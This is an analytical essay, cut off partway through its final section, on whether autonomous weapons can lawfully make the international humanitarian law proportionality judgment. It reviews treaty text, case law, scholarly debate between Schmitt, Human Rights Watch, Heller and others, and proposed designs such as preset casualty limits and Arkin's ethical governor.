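# Can machines make proportionality judgments? The humanitarian law objection to autonomous weapons

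## What the proportionality rule asks an attacker to judge

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Since about 2012, lawyers, armed forces and campaigners have disagreed over whether anyone can obey this rule while using a weapon that finds its own targets, and over how much of the weighing, if any, the law lets a machine do.

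### Weapons that find their own targets

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But the definitions in use are similar, and describe a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated it.

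The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL and assists victims of war, uses a definition of this kind. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that once the user activates an autonomous weapon, the user no longer chooses the individual target. The weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar reflections, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalised description of, say, a type of armoured vehicle. The user may know what kind of object the profile describes, but usually not which one will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

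Some weapons already work this way. Close-in defence guns on warships detect incoming missiles by their speed and altitude and can fire on them automatically. Certain loitering munitions, flying bombs that circle over an area in search of a target, have a mode that fits the definition. Mines, the crudest case, also fit it, since they explode when something comes near or touches them. None of these weapons needs artificial intelligence. The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, weapons that lock on to a target a person has already picked, and decision support systems, which advise a person on targeting but do not apply force themselves.

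Armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. The proportionality rule is seldom hard to apply in these cases because there is little civilian harm to weigh. It would matter far more for weapons that search for vehicles or people where civilians live, and the ICRC reports that military investment is moving towards a wider range of targets and situations.

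### The rule and whom it binds

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the proportionality rule in three places. Article 51(5)(b) classes as indiscriminate, and so bans, any attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, civilian injuries, damage to civilian objects or a combination of these, if that harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call such harm incidental harm, or collateral damage. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that fails this test. Under Article 57(2)(b), the duty continues after the decision to launch, and the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

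Article 49 defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, so the proportionality rule also covers a gun that protects a ship. There is a separate dispute about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins.

Before judging proportionality, an attacker must satisfy the principle of distinction, which allows aiming only at combatants and military objectives. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out this order in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), its trial of the general who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Under the judgment, commanders first ascertain that the target is military and then consider the harm that striking it would do to civilians. The judges also held that the ban on making civilians the object of attack has no exception for military necessity. Proportionality therefore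 never permits an attack on civilians, and applies only to people and property that the attacker expects to harm without aiming at them.

Attackers also have a duty to take precautions, which is separate from proportionality. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. This duty applies even when the expected harm is not excessive. For example, if a commander could destroy an ammunition depot just as well at night, when the workshop next door is empty, the depot's military value would not by itself justify striking at noon.

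By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The proportionality rule still binds these states through customary international law, which grows out of general practice that states accept as law. In remarks quoted by the Charity & Security Network, Els Debuf, who headed the ICRC's project on customary law, explained that a customary rule binds a state even without its formal acceptance, provided the underlying practice is widespread, representative and virtually uniform.

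Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, conclude that the proportionality rule is customary law. Their Rule 14 repeats the treaty's wording almost exactly, but they find that it holds in civil wars as well as in wars between states, whereas Additional Protocol I deals with international conflicts. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013), a law professor at the US Naval War College who argues that such weapons could be lawful, also treats the rule as customary. Schmitt cites the handbook on the law of naval operations that the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard use. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, so the rule's appearance in its own handbook is fairly strong evidence that the rule is custom. Hardly anyone in the debate over autonomous weapons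 denies that the proportionality rule applies, so the debate is about how to apply it.

### Harm, advantage and the comparison

Someone planning an attack has to judge how much incidental harm to expect, how much military advantage to anticipate, and whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. These are different kinds of task, so someone could think a machine is good at one and hopeless at another.

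Estimating the harm is mostly prediction. The attacker considers who and what is near the target, what the weapon will do to them, and how certain those estimates are. Armed forces have a formal procedure for part of this, called collateral damage estimation. Only harm to civilians and civilian objects counts. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are, so someone of uncertain status near the target counts as a possible civilian casualty.

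Indirect harm counts too. A strike on an electricity substation that feeds an army headquarters may also stop the pumps that supply a district with clean water, and the resulting illness can do more harm than the blast. The ICRC holds that an attacker must include such "reverberating" effects whenever they are reasonably foreseeable and the attack causes them, however far away or long afterwards they occur. This makes the estimate much harder, because the attacker needs to know something about how a city works as well as the blast radius and building materials. Somebody also has to decide how remote a consequence can be before it stops being reasonably foreseeable, which is not a purely factual judgment.

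The second estimate, of military advantage, depends even more on circumstances. "Concrete and direct" means that the gain must be substantial and relatively close, so speculative benefits do not count. Schmitt gives the example of a command post whose destruction would probably kill five civilians. Early in a war, destroying it may disrupt the enemy's whole effort. Once the enemy's forces are in disarray and close to defeat, the same strike gains much less. The attack could therefore be lawful in the first case and unlawful in the second, even though the expected deaths are the same. Similarly, destroying a tank far from the front brings less advantage than destroying one that is firing effectively on friendly troops. The advantage depends on the state of the battle around the tank and on what the attacker's own side is trying to do, so an attacker cannot determine it by examining the tank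 more closely.

States also disagree about how much of a battle to include when assessing military advantage. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have said that an attacker should consider the advantage of the attack "as a whole" and not of isolated parts of it, and the US Defense Department's law of war manual takes a similar position. Including more of the battle can make more civilian harm from a single strike appear justified. For example, destroying one radar may achieve little in itself but a lot as part of an assault on an entire air-defence system.

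The ICRC accepts the wider frame for strikes that form a concerted attack, and uses almost the same radar example. It adds that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that unconnected strikes must be judged separately. That limit seems necessary, since otherwise an attacker could weigh the harm of any one strike against the benefit of winning the war. However, ICRC position papers do not bind states, and how far "the attack as a whole" extends remains unsettled. The choice of frame could decide whether an attack counts as proportionate when an autonomous weapon may strike several times after one activation.

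The attacker must then compare the expected incidental harm, *H*, with the anticipated military advantage, *A*. A calculator could apply a rule of the form "do not attack if *H* is greater than *k* times *A*", but the law provides no common unit for *H* and *A* and no value for *k*. There is no agreed number of civilian lives that a tank is worth, and the treaty sets no number of deaths that is always too many or always acceptable. *H* itself combines deaths, injuries and wrecked buildings, and the treaty provides no way to convert one into another.

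The wording also does not specify how to weigh risk. A strike certain to kill five civilians and a strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing fifty have the same average toll, but the phrase "may be expected to cause" does not settle whether an attacker should regard them as equally bad.

The comparison still has a clear answer in some cases. Hardly anyone, for example, would defend flattening an occupied apartment block to hit one parked army truck. But in many less extreme cases, two conscientious officers with the same information may reach different answers, and nobody could tell from the text of the rule which of them is wrong.

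### What the attacker could have known

The treaty refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, so a lawyer judging an attack afterwards must consider what the attacker could have foreseen rather than what actually happened. In Schmitt's example, an attacker reasonably expects a strike to cause five incidental deaths, but it causes fifteen. The attacker has not broken the rule, so long as five deaths would not have been excessive for the advantage anticipated. Conversely, launching a strike that could be expected to kill far too many people is unlawful even if the bomb fails to go off.

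The tribunal that tried Galić reasoned in the same way. Its digest of the case, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), records that the judges pointed to the two forward-looking words and to Germany's declaration on ratifying the Protocol, which rejects judgment by hindsight. They then applied the test to a shelling incident in Sarajevo in which half the victims were soldiers. The judges held that when the planners conceived the attack, they could clearly have expected civilian harm out of proportion to the advantage, even though a simple count of the casualties might have made the attack look defensible.

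Although the rule looks forward, it holds the attacker's expectations to an objective standard. In paragraph 58 of the judgment, the ICTY asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have foreseen by using the available information sensibly. If that person could have expected excessive civilian casualties, the attack was disproportionate. Lawyers usually call this the reasonable commander standard, although the judges wrote "person". It allows for uncertainty in combat by considering only the information that was available, but it does not excuse an officer who had that information and ignored it. To convict someone of a crime, prosecutors must also show that the accused launched the attack wilfully and knew of circumstances giving rise to the expectation of excessive casualties.

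The duty to cancel or suspend an attack means that attackers must keep judging proportionality after launch. For example, a pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the target has to reconsider whether the attack is proportionate. The ICRC holds that attackers should gather and analyse information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own.

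The usual reference on how much latitude the rule leaves is Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues, *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, which the ICRC published in 1987 to explain the treaty in the light of its text and drafting history. In the passage that Schmitt quotes, the commentary allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment" and describes the weighing as above all a matter of "common sense and good faith". These phrases are not in the treaty, but both sides of the dispute over autonomous weapons rely on them. Human Rights Watch, the campaigning organisation that called for a ban in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, acknowledges the passage, which has an obvious appeal for critics because common sense and good faith are qualities that people have. Schmitt cites the same passage to answer the objection that any limit programmed into a weapon would be subjective,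 arguing that commanders' own judgments are subjective too.

The treaty's wording does not settle whether a human must make the proportionality judgment. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC reads as meaning human beings. Article 51(5)(b) describes a kind of attack and does not specify who should assess it. Boulanin and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two ways of reading IHL as a whole. On one reading, armed forces may combine people and machines however they like as long as the effects are lawful. On the other, the law also requires human beings to do the evaluating. They find no general answer in existing law to how much human involvement compliance requires.

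## The argument that only a person can do the weighing

The best-known case against letting a machine judge proportionality is in Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. The argument starts from the premise that the test is subjective. A small change in the facts can make a lawful attack unlawful, so commanders have to judge case by case. Human Rights Watch infers that programmers could not prepare a weapon for every situation it might face, and that the weapon would have to interpret events for itself as they unfolded.

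The last step in the argument is that a machine could not do this. The report says that the test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data", and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes in human judgment. Schmitt quotes this sentence to dispute it.

The claim that a machine cannot be prepared for every situation is weaker than it looks. Commanders cannot foresee every situation either, so they extend their training and experience to new cases. A program that learns from examples can also do this to some degree, though a list of hand-written rules cannot. The number of possible scenarios therefore does not prove much by itself, and the argument depends on human judgment having something that a machine cannot reproduce.

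### The enemy leader and the school bus

Human Rights Watch gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that has correctly identified an enemy leader in a city and must decide whether it may lawfully fire. Cars come and go around the target, and a school bus may enter the scene, so the expected harm to civilians keeps changing. The aircraft must also weigh that harm against the value of killing the leader, which depends on who the leader is and on the stage of the war.

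Accounting for the bus is mostly a problem of detection and prediction. The aircraft has to recognise a bus, estimate how many people are on board and predict where it will be when the missile lands. Machines may well become good at this. Schmitt has no doubt that programmers could give an autonomous weapon a version of collateral damage estimation. He expects it to be about as reliable as the existing procedure, which already relies heavily on scientific algorithms.

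The leader's military value is harder to assess because it depends on things a camera can't record, such as which operations the leader controls and how quickly a deputy could take over. Schmitt conceded in 2013 that machines were unlikely "in the near future" to make robust assessments of military advantage.

But suppose the aircraft correctly estimated that the strike would probably delay an enemy offensive by a week and would probably kill twelve children. It would still have to decide whether twelve deaths are excessive for a week's delay, and more data about the bus or the leader would not answer that.

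The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, offers a partial reply in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that the weighing would be easy for a machine sent after a target as important as Osama bin Laden, because only massive incidental harm would then be excessive. This seems right for such targets, but the case is easy because people have already decided how much bin Laden's death is worth. The example doesn't show how a machine would weigh the death of a mid-ranking commander against the deaths of passengers on a full bus.

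### Ability, value and delegation

The school bus example mixes claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- **Ability:** machines cannot make the judgment well enough. This is a prediction about technology, and better technology could refute it.
- **Value:** whether harm is "excessive" is a value judgment, so there is no quantity for a machine to compute. Engineering progress does not bear on this directly. What matters is whether anyone can put civilian harm and military advantage on a common scale.
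- **Delegation:** the law addresses people, so a person may not hand the judgment over even to a machine that would make it well. The evidence here is the text of the treaty and how states and courts interpret it.

*Losing Humanity* relies mainly on the ability claim, with some support from the value claim. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) does the same in more cautious language. It is mainly about human rights law, and its only paragraph on proportionality in war says that autonomous weapons "could also face obstacles" in applying the test. The organisation thinks it unlikely that anyone could design them to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in unanticipated situations. It says future systems will process complex information better, but finds it implausible that they could ever do everything that protecting the right to life requires.

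Human Rights Watch says more about judgment in the 2025 report's discussion of policing, where proportionality instead means using no more force than the threat warrants. It adopts a definition of judgment as the ability to make considered decisions or reach reasonable conclusions from the available information. That definition does not exclude machines. Human Rights Watch excludes them by adding that judgment requires human capacities for reason and reflection, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

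Human Rights Watch also raises an objection that no technical advance would answer: a machine violates human dignity when it kills, because it cannot understand the value of a life. But this applies just as much to a strike on a lone soldier in an empty desert, where there is no civilian harm to weigh. It is therefore an objection to machines killing people at all, not specifically to their making proportionality judgments.

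### Whether inability justifies a ban

Schmitt replies that autonomous weapons could still be lawful even if machines cannot do the weighing. IHL has one set of rules about which weapons are unlawful in themselves and another about how an attacker may use lawful ones. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful even against enemy troops, while a rifle is a lawful weapon that a soldier can use unlawfully by shooting a civilian.

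Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War show that a weapon with poor abilities can be unlawful in some uses without being unlawful in itself. They were too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert, and it did hit some very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians.

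Schmitt applies the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. A commander could still lawfully use it against a tank formation in remote desert, or launch it from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes, because with no civilians in the area there is no incidental harm to weigh. Something must keep the weapon in such places, such as its maximum range or limits that an operator programs into it. On Schmitt's account, an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities but unable to distinguish civilians from combatants would be unlawful in itself. And a person who launches any autonomous weapon into a situation where its attacks are likely to cause excessive harm has broken the proportionality rule.

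This is a good answer to the claim that existing law already forbids all such weapons. It is less effective against a proposal for a new treaty, since states can ban a weapon that has some lawful uses. Many did so in 1997 with anti-personnel mines, which an army could in principle lay where no civilian goes. One reason for such a ban is that armies do not reliably keep weapons to their lawful uses, and Schmitt himself writes that unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare". He opposes a ban because it would give up weapons that might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, and because he considers it premature to ban systems nobody has yet built. The second reason is weaker now than it was in 2013. Heller reports the use of weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, although some of the drones he discusses normally have a person supervising them.

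The two sides have also moved somewhat closer. The treaty Human Rights Watch now wants would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. It would allow others under rules that could limit where and how long they operate and what they may attack. These limits resemble Schmitt's conditions for lawful use. The main disagreement is now about weapons that target people and weapons for use among civilians. Schmitt's desert and high-seas examples do not address the second case.

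### Real soldiers and ideal ones

Anyone who wants to use an autonomous weapon among civilians has to say how good its judgment must be. Heller argues that critics set the standard by imagining a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls negative emotions and acts on that reasoning. Such soldiers are rare in combat. He reviews psychological research on biases, fatigue, stress and fear, and concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than people do.

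He makes the point with another example from *Losing Humanity*, in which children run towards a soldier with toy guns while their frightened mother shouts. Heller concedes that, if the guns looked real, a person would be better than a machine at recognising that the children were playing. He then changes the example so that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die, and the children are fifteen years old. That soldier might well shoot. Heller says that people's ability to judge correctly does not mean that they will.

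Schmitt cites the American warship USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. But like the toy guns, this case is about identifying the target. It shows that people misread facts under stress, which matters for estimating harm, but it does not show how well they weigh harm against advantage.

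Heller is more guarded about proportionality itself. He accepts that autonomous weapons will struggle with it in some environments, and that people often cannot express harm and advantage in terms that can be compared mathematically. He replies that human soldiers have the same difficulty. A cruise missile can take up to 15 minutes to reach its target, and civilians may arrive in the meantime. He adds that more accurate weapons cause less incidental harm, so there would be fewer hard cases to weigh. Greater accuracy helps if the weapon selects the right target and hits it, but it would not protect the school bus if the only available warhead would destroy the whole street.

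In May 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published replies to Heller. In one of them, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that critics believe in ideal soldiers. They argue that humans and IHL fit each other, flaws included, because people designed the law around human capacities and limits. They also accuse Heller of the opposite mistake, comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. Some of his evidence for machine vision comes from companies. He takes one figure, nearly 95% accuracy in recognising weapons, from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic doubt that such results would carry over to a battlefield, where the data are poor and the enemy is trying to deceive the system.

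This criticism of Heller's evidence is fair, but it applies to the technology of a particular period, and later systems may do better. It is also much more about recognition than weighing.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative*, questions the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. There are no good statistics on how often people make targeting errors, so there is no clear human benchmark for a machine to beat. States have also not agreed on an acceptable error rate. And armed forces mostly intend to combine people with machines, so their joint performance is what matters.

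Bo's example is Lavender, an Israeli decision support system that nominates people as targets. A source told the magazine *+972* that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Nobody can do much weighing in 20 seconds, so the example suggests that requiring human approval does not ensure human judgment. Critics who want a person to approve each strike therefore need to say how much time and information that person must have.

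In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) says that his standard is relative. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if it can show that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would. He allows that this could take decades, or never happen, for close-quarters fighting in dense cities. He answers Bo's point about benchmarks by saying that psychologists have studied decision-making under stress and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. But shooting accuracy is weak evidence of whether a commander gave the right weight to the people on the bus.

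Heller also complains that his critics assert, without explaining why, that IHL always requires human judgment. He thinks much of IHL has a "machine logic", because it relies on binary categories that people can usually apply by looking. A person is a combatant or a civilian, and a soldier has raised his hands or has not. This is plausible for much of the principle of distinction. But whether civilian harm is "excessive" is a matter of degree that people can't judge just by looking, and Heller's examples do not include it. He is more careful on this point in his 2023 article than in his rejoinder.

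### Whether anyone can compute "excessive"

Two early critics whom Heller quotes make the value claim most clearly. The philosopher Peter Asaro wrote in 2012 that a proportionality decision weighs human lives against military objectives, and that "none of these are fixed values". In his view, the moral decisions that go into the weighing partly set the values. A commander who decides that a bridge is not worth a family's lives is helping to set the bridge's value, rather than comparing two values that were already known. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had argued in 2008 that the decision requires human judgment because no sensor could help a robot make it.

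One response to this argument is to find a common unit. Elliot Winter, a legal scholar, proposes counting both sides of the comparison in lives and injuries. The attacker would estimate how many people the strike will kill or injure and how many deaths and injuries it will prevent, then compare the two.

Heller rejects the proposal, although it would help his case. He thinks such quantification already contains value judgments, and borrows an example from Jeroen van den Boogaard in which the attacker must compare the loss of vital civilian infrastructure with the destruction of one tank and four soldiers. Winter's method would also require people to decide, before doing the arithmetic, whether a soldier's life counts as much as a civilian's and how to count lives that an advance might save months later.

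So a machine cannot find the exchange rate between harm and advantage by measuring the world. It could still apply a rate that people gave it, such as a limit on civilian deaths for each type of target, which is roughly what Schmitt suggests. Jarna Petman, another legal scholar, objects that the analysis depends too much on context for rules such as three civilian casualties per tank. If Petman is right, fixed ratios will often give bad answers, but a machine might instead learn to imitate the verdicts of experienced commanders without any explicit ratio. Whether this would work depends partly on how much those commanders agree.

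### How consistently people apply the rule

*Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested this experimentally. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan is a researcher, the participants included 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries and 234 military officers. The researchers also tested laypeople. The study assessed whether the experts agreed with one another, whether answers responded to the factors that ought to matter, and how well participants resisted bias.

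*Unreliable Protection* reports that experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the relevant factors. Three of the researchers, de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, returned to the results in a later article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022). They describe the experiment as showing that experts still cannot reach reasonable convergence on how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of striking a legitimate target. They think the disagreement is wide enough to cast serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance.

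A separate experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists, and also found that their proportionality judgments responded to the facts that ought to matter. It tested proportionality as a general legal method for deciding between conflicting values, so it is only indirect evidence about the IHL rule.

Together these results suggest that trained people know which considerations count and in which direction, but disagree about where the limit lies. Two officers may both accept less harm for a less important target and still differ greatly over how much harm that target justifies. The participants' survey answers do not show how they would decide in combat, but Heller's evidence on stress suggests that they would do no better there.

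This weakens the ability claim. If experts disagree widely, a machine that disagrees with one expert may only be doing what other experts do. Critics can fairly demand that a machine respond to the relevant facts as well as officers do, since officers apparently meet that standard and laypeople do not, but they cannot fairly demand that it find the correct answer where qualified people cannot agree on one. A developer could test a machine's response to the facts by changing one at a time, such as the number of passengers on the bus.

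The same disagreement also leaves developers without an agreed set of answers for training a machine or marking its results. A company could train one to match the lawyers of a single army, and it might then be more consistent than any group of officers. But consistent judgments can still be wrong, and a machine with too permissive a limit would repeat the same error in every strike.

De Wijze and colleagues respond to the disagreement by proposing to assess proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. This might help the case against autonomous weapons. If the rule is partly about the care and good faith of the person deciding, a machine that gave acceptable answers would still lack something the rule requires. But the proposal is philosophical, and the usual legal test depends on what a reasonable person could have expected, not on the attacker's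 character.

### Whether a person may hand the judgment over

These experiments are irrelevant to the delegation claim, because a legal system can reserve a decision for people even if they decide inconsistently. Judges, for example, often give different sentences for similar crimes, and a computer could be more uniform, but that would not give it the authority to pass sentence. If IHL reserves the proportionality judgment for people, evidence that they make it badly is a reason to train them better, or perhaps to change the law.

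Schwarz and Renic come close to this position when they argue that IHL assumes human agency, and that nobody should judge people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness. Bo quotes the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, who objects that comparing the two treats an algorithm's output as if it were human judgment. The drafters may have had people in mind, but in 1977 there was hardly any alternative, so their assumption does not show that they meant to forbid delegating the judgment to machines. Heller has some reason to ask for a fuller explanation.

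Heller himself objects that it would be wrong to reject autonomous weapons if they caused fewer civilian deaths and less unnecessary suffering. This is a serious moral argument, and anyone who holds the delegation claim has to accept that following it might sometimes lead to more deaths. But the argument is about what the law should be, so it doesn't establish that the treaty as it stands lets "those who plan or decide upon an attack" leave the weighing to a weapon.

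He makes a better legal argument in his 2023 article. He argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself, so the people who determined what it would attack have made the decision to kill. On this view, a person can use an autonomous weapon without delegating the judgment. Schmitt similarly holds the person who launches the weapon responsible for the proportionality of the attacks that follow.

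Schwarz and Renic answer that setting the rules for a weapon whose particular targets nobody can know in advance may not be the same as deciding to kill at the moment of the strike. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, went further, arguing that a human being should "decide afresh" each time the question of using force arises. The ICRC instead focuses on what the user can foresee before switching the weapon on. All of them want a human to decide at some point, but they disagree about how much that person must know about the particular strike, and so about whether it matters that an officer who approved attacks on "enemy leaders in this city" that morning did not know about the bus.

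## How a machine could be made to do the weighing

In the simplest proposed design, an officer tells the weapon how many civilian deaths to accept for each kind of target. The officer can do this without knowing in advance which civilians will be nearby. In other designs, programmers write the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage into the software, or leave it to a program that has learned from human writing.

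### Preset limits on civilian deaths

A preset limit would build on the collateral damage estimates that armed forces already make. According to Schmitt, planners estimate the number of civilian casualties by considering the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, what the nearby buildings are made of and how likely civilians are to be inside.

Armed forces use the estimate to decide how senior the approving officer must be, not whether the strike is lawful. That officer then judges proportionality by weighing the estimate against the military advantage, which the procedure leaves out.

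Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, reports two cut-offs that US forces have used, which the legal scholar Gregory McNeal pieced together from leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported cut-off for urban strikes was 35. These numbers triggered review and do not show how much the US military valued a target. Whether a strike is lawful also depends on the target's importance, so a strike expected to kill 29 people could be unlawful if the target were a single truck, and one expected to kill 40 could be lawful if the target were important enough.

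In Schmitt's 2013 proposal, a limit on civilian harm would determine whether the weapon fires. People would set the limit for each type of target at a level they judged would generally be proportionate. The system could then raise or lower it for listed variables. Schmitt gives the example of a tank, which matters more if it belongs to a concentration of tanks or is heading towards the front. Because military advantage varies so much, he says the starting limit would have to be very conservative, and operators would have to be able to change it as the war develops.

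As an example with invented numbers, suppose the base limit for a tank is two civilian deaths. The system adds two to the limit if the tank is part of a concentration, adds one if it is heading for the front and subtracts one if it is heading away. In each case below, the system expects the strike to kill four civilians.

| Situation | Limit | Expected deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in a concentration, heading for the front | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 4 | Fire |
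| Lone tank, heading away from the front | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 | Hold fire |
| Tank in a concentration, heading for a front it cannot reach because the only bridge is down | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 4 | Fire |

None of the variables covers the bridge. Destroying those tanks today gains little, and an officer who knew this might well find four deaths excessive. Programmers could add a variable for bridges, but the list would still leave out fuel shortages, orders to withdraw and much else.

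The system can also err in the other direction. The lone tank might be on its way to cut off a retreating friendly unit, and holding fire could then get soldiers killed. But holding fire would not break the proportionality rule, which never requires anyone to attack. A low starting figure helps because it makes most of the system's mistakes lawful.

A limit per strike also does not cap total civilian deaths. Ten strikes like the one in the first row would kill about 40 civilians, and the rule as Schmitt describes it does not include a count across strikes.

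Keeping the limit up to date may be harder than Schmitt's proposal suggests. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) expect armed forces to want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the link to a human operator and combat may become too fast for people to direct. In those conditions nobody could adjust the limit, and the weapon would keep using the one set that morning.

Schmitt doubts that machines can assess military advantage well, so he has people do most of that work beforehand. He accepts that the algorithms would not cover every scenario, but replies that people in combat can't foresee everything either and that the law requires only reasonableness. That is a fair reply, but an officer who is surprised can at least notice that the bridge is down and ask whether it matters.

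### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of a more elaborate design in 2009, with US Army funding. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it works in this order:

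1. It turns sensor data and mission information into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions, taken from the law of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that limit when troops may use force. A single match stops the attack.
3. It looks for an order that requires an attack on this kind of target, and holds fire if there is none.
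4. It takes the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected death and damage.
5. If that is still too much for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. When no weapons remain, it holds fire.

Most of the computing happens in step 4, which concerns the duty to take precautions. A computer should be better than a pilot at searching thousands of release positions for the least harmful one. The proportionality judgment comes in step 5, where the governor looks up the answer in a small table. The table grades the target's "military necessity" from 1 to 5 and the collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 justifies low damage, levels 3 and 4 justify medium, and level 5 justifies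 high, so the table sets no upper limit on the damage for a level 5 target.

Arkin's team supplied these values and described them as purely hypothetical. They also made up the weapons' blast radii and hit rates. The necessity level came from the mission settings, so the governor did not calculate how much the target mattered.

The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the target was close to a cultural landmark, so the governor never reached the proportionality step. The programmed ban was stricter than the law, which protects cultural property but does not automatically protect soldiers standing near it.

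The other scenario placed an enemy convoy with a necessity level of 2 between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would destroy the convoy and spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because the table permits low damage at level 2. By filling in the table, the designers had already decided whether destroying a small convoy was worth risking the lives of the taxi's passengers.

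These demonstrations showed that the program followed its own rules, but they did not test whether the rules gave lawful answers. They also did not test whether real sensors could supply the facts, because the team assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin calls this work very preliminary but is convinced that machines can eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear. It can have better sensors, combine more information in less time, and operate without fear or anger. It need not force new information to fit prior expectations. It could also watch the soldiers it works with and report any violations.

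Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

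This is a good argument for using machines where soldiers lash out or panic, but it has much less to do with weighing. The survey is about abuse and attitudes among troops, not how commanders approve air strikes. None of Arkin's reasons explains how a machine would determine what a target is worth, and a lack of anger would not stop a robot from applying a bad table.

### Writing the rule as a formula

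Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, replace the table with a formula. An attack passes their proportionality test if

*H* / *A* ≤ *p*,

where *H* and *A* are again the incidental harm and the military advantage, and *p* is the threshold above which harm becomes excessive.

To get *H* and *A*, the system lists the possible attacks and predicts the possible results of each, with probabilities. It scores each result for civilian harm and for military advantage, then averages each set of scores, weighted by probability. To produce the scores, human annotators rate a set of example results, and a learning program extends their ratings to results that nobody has rated.

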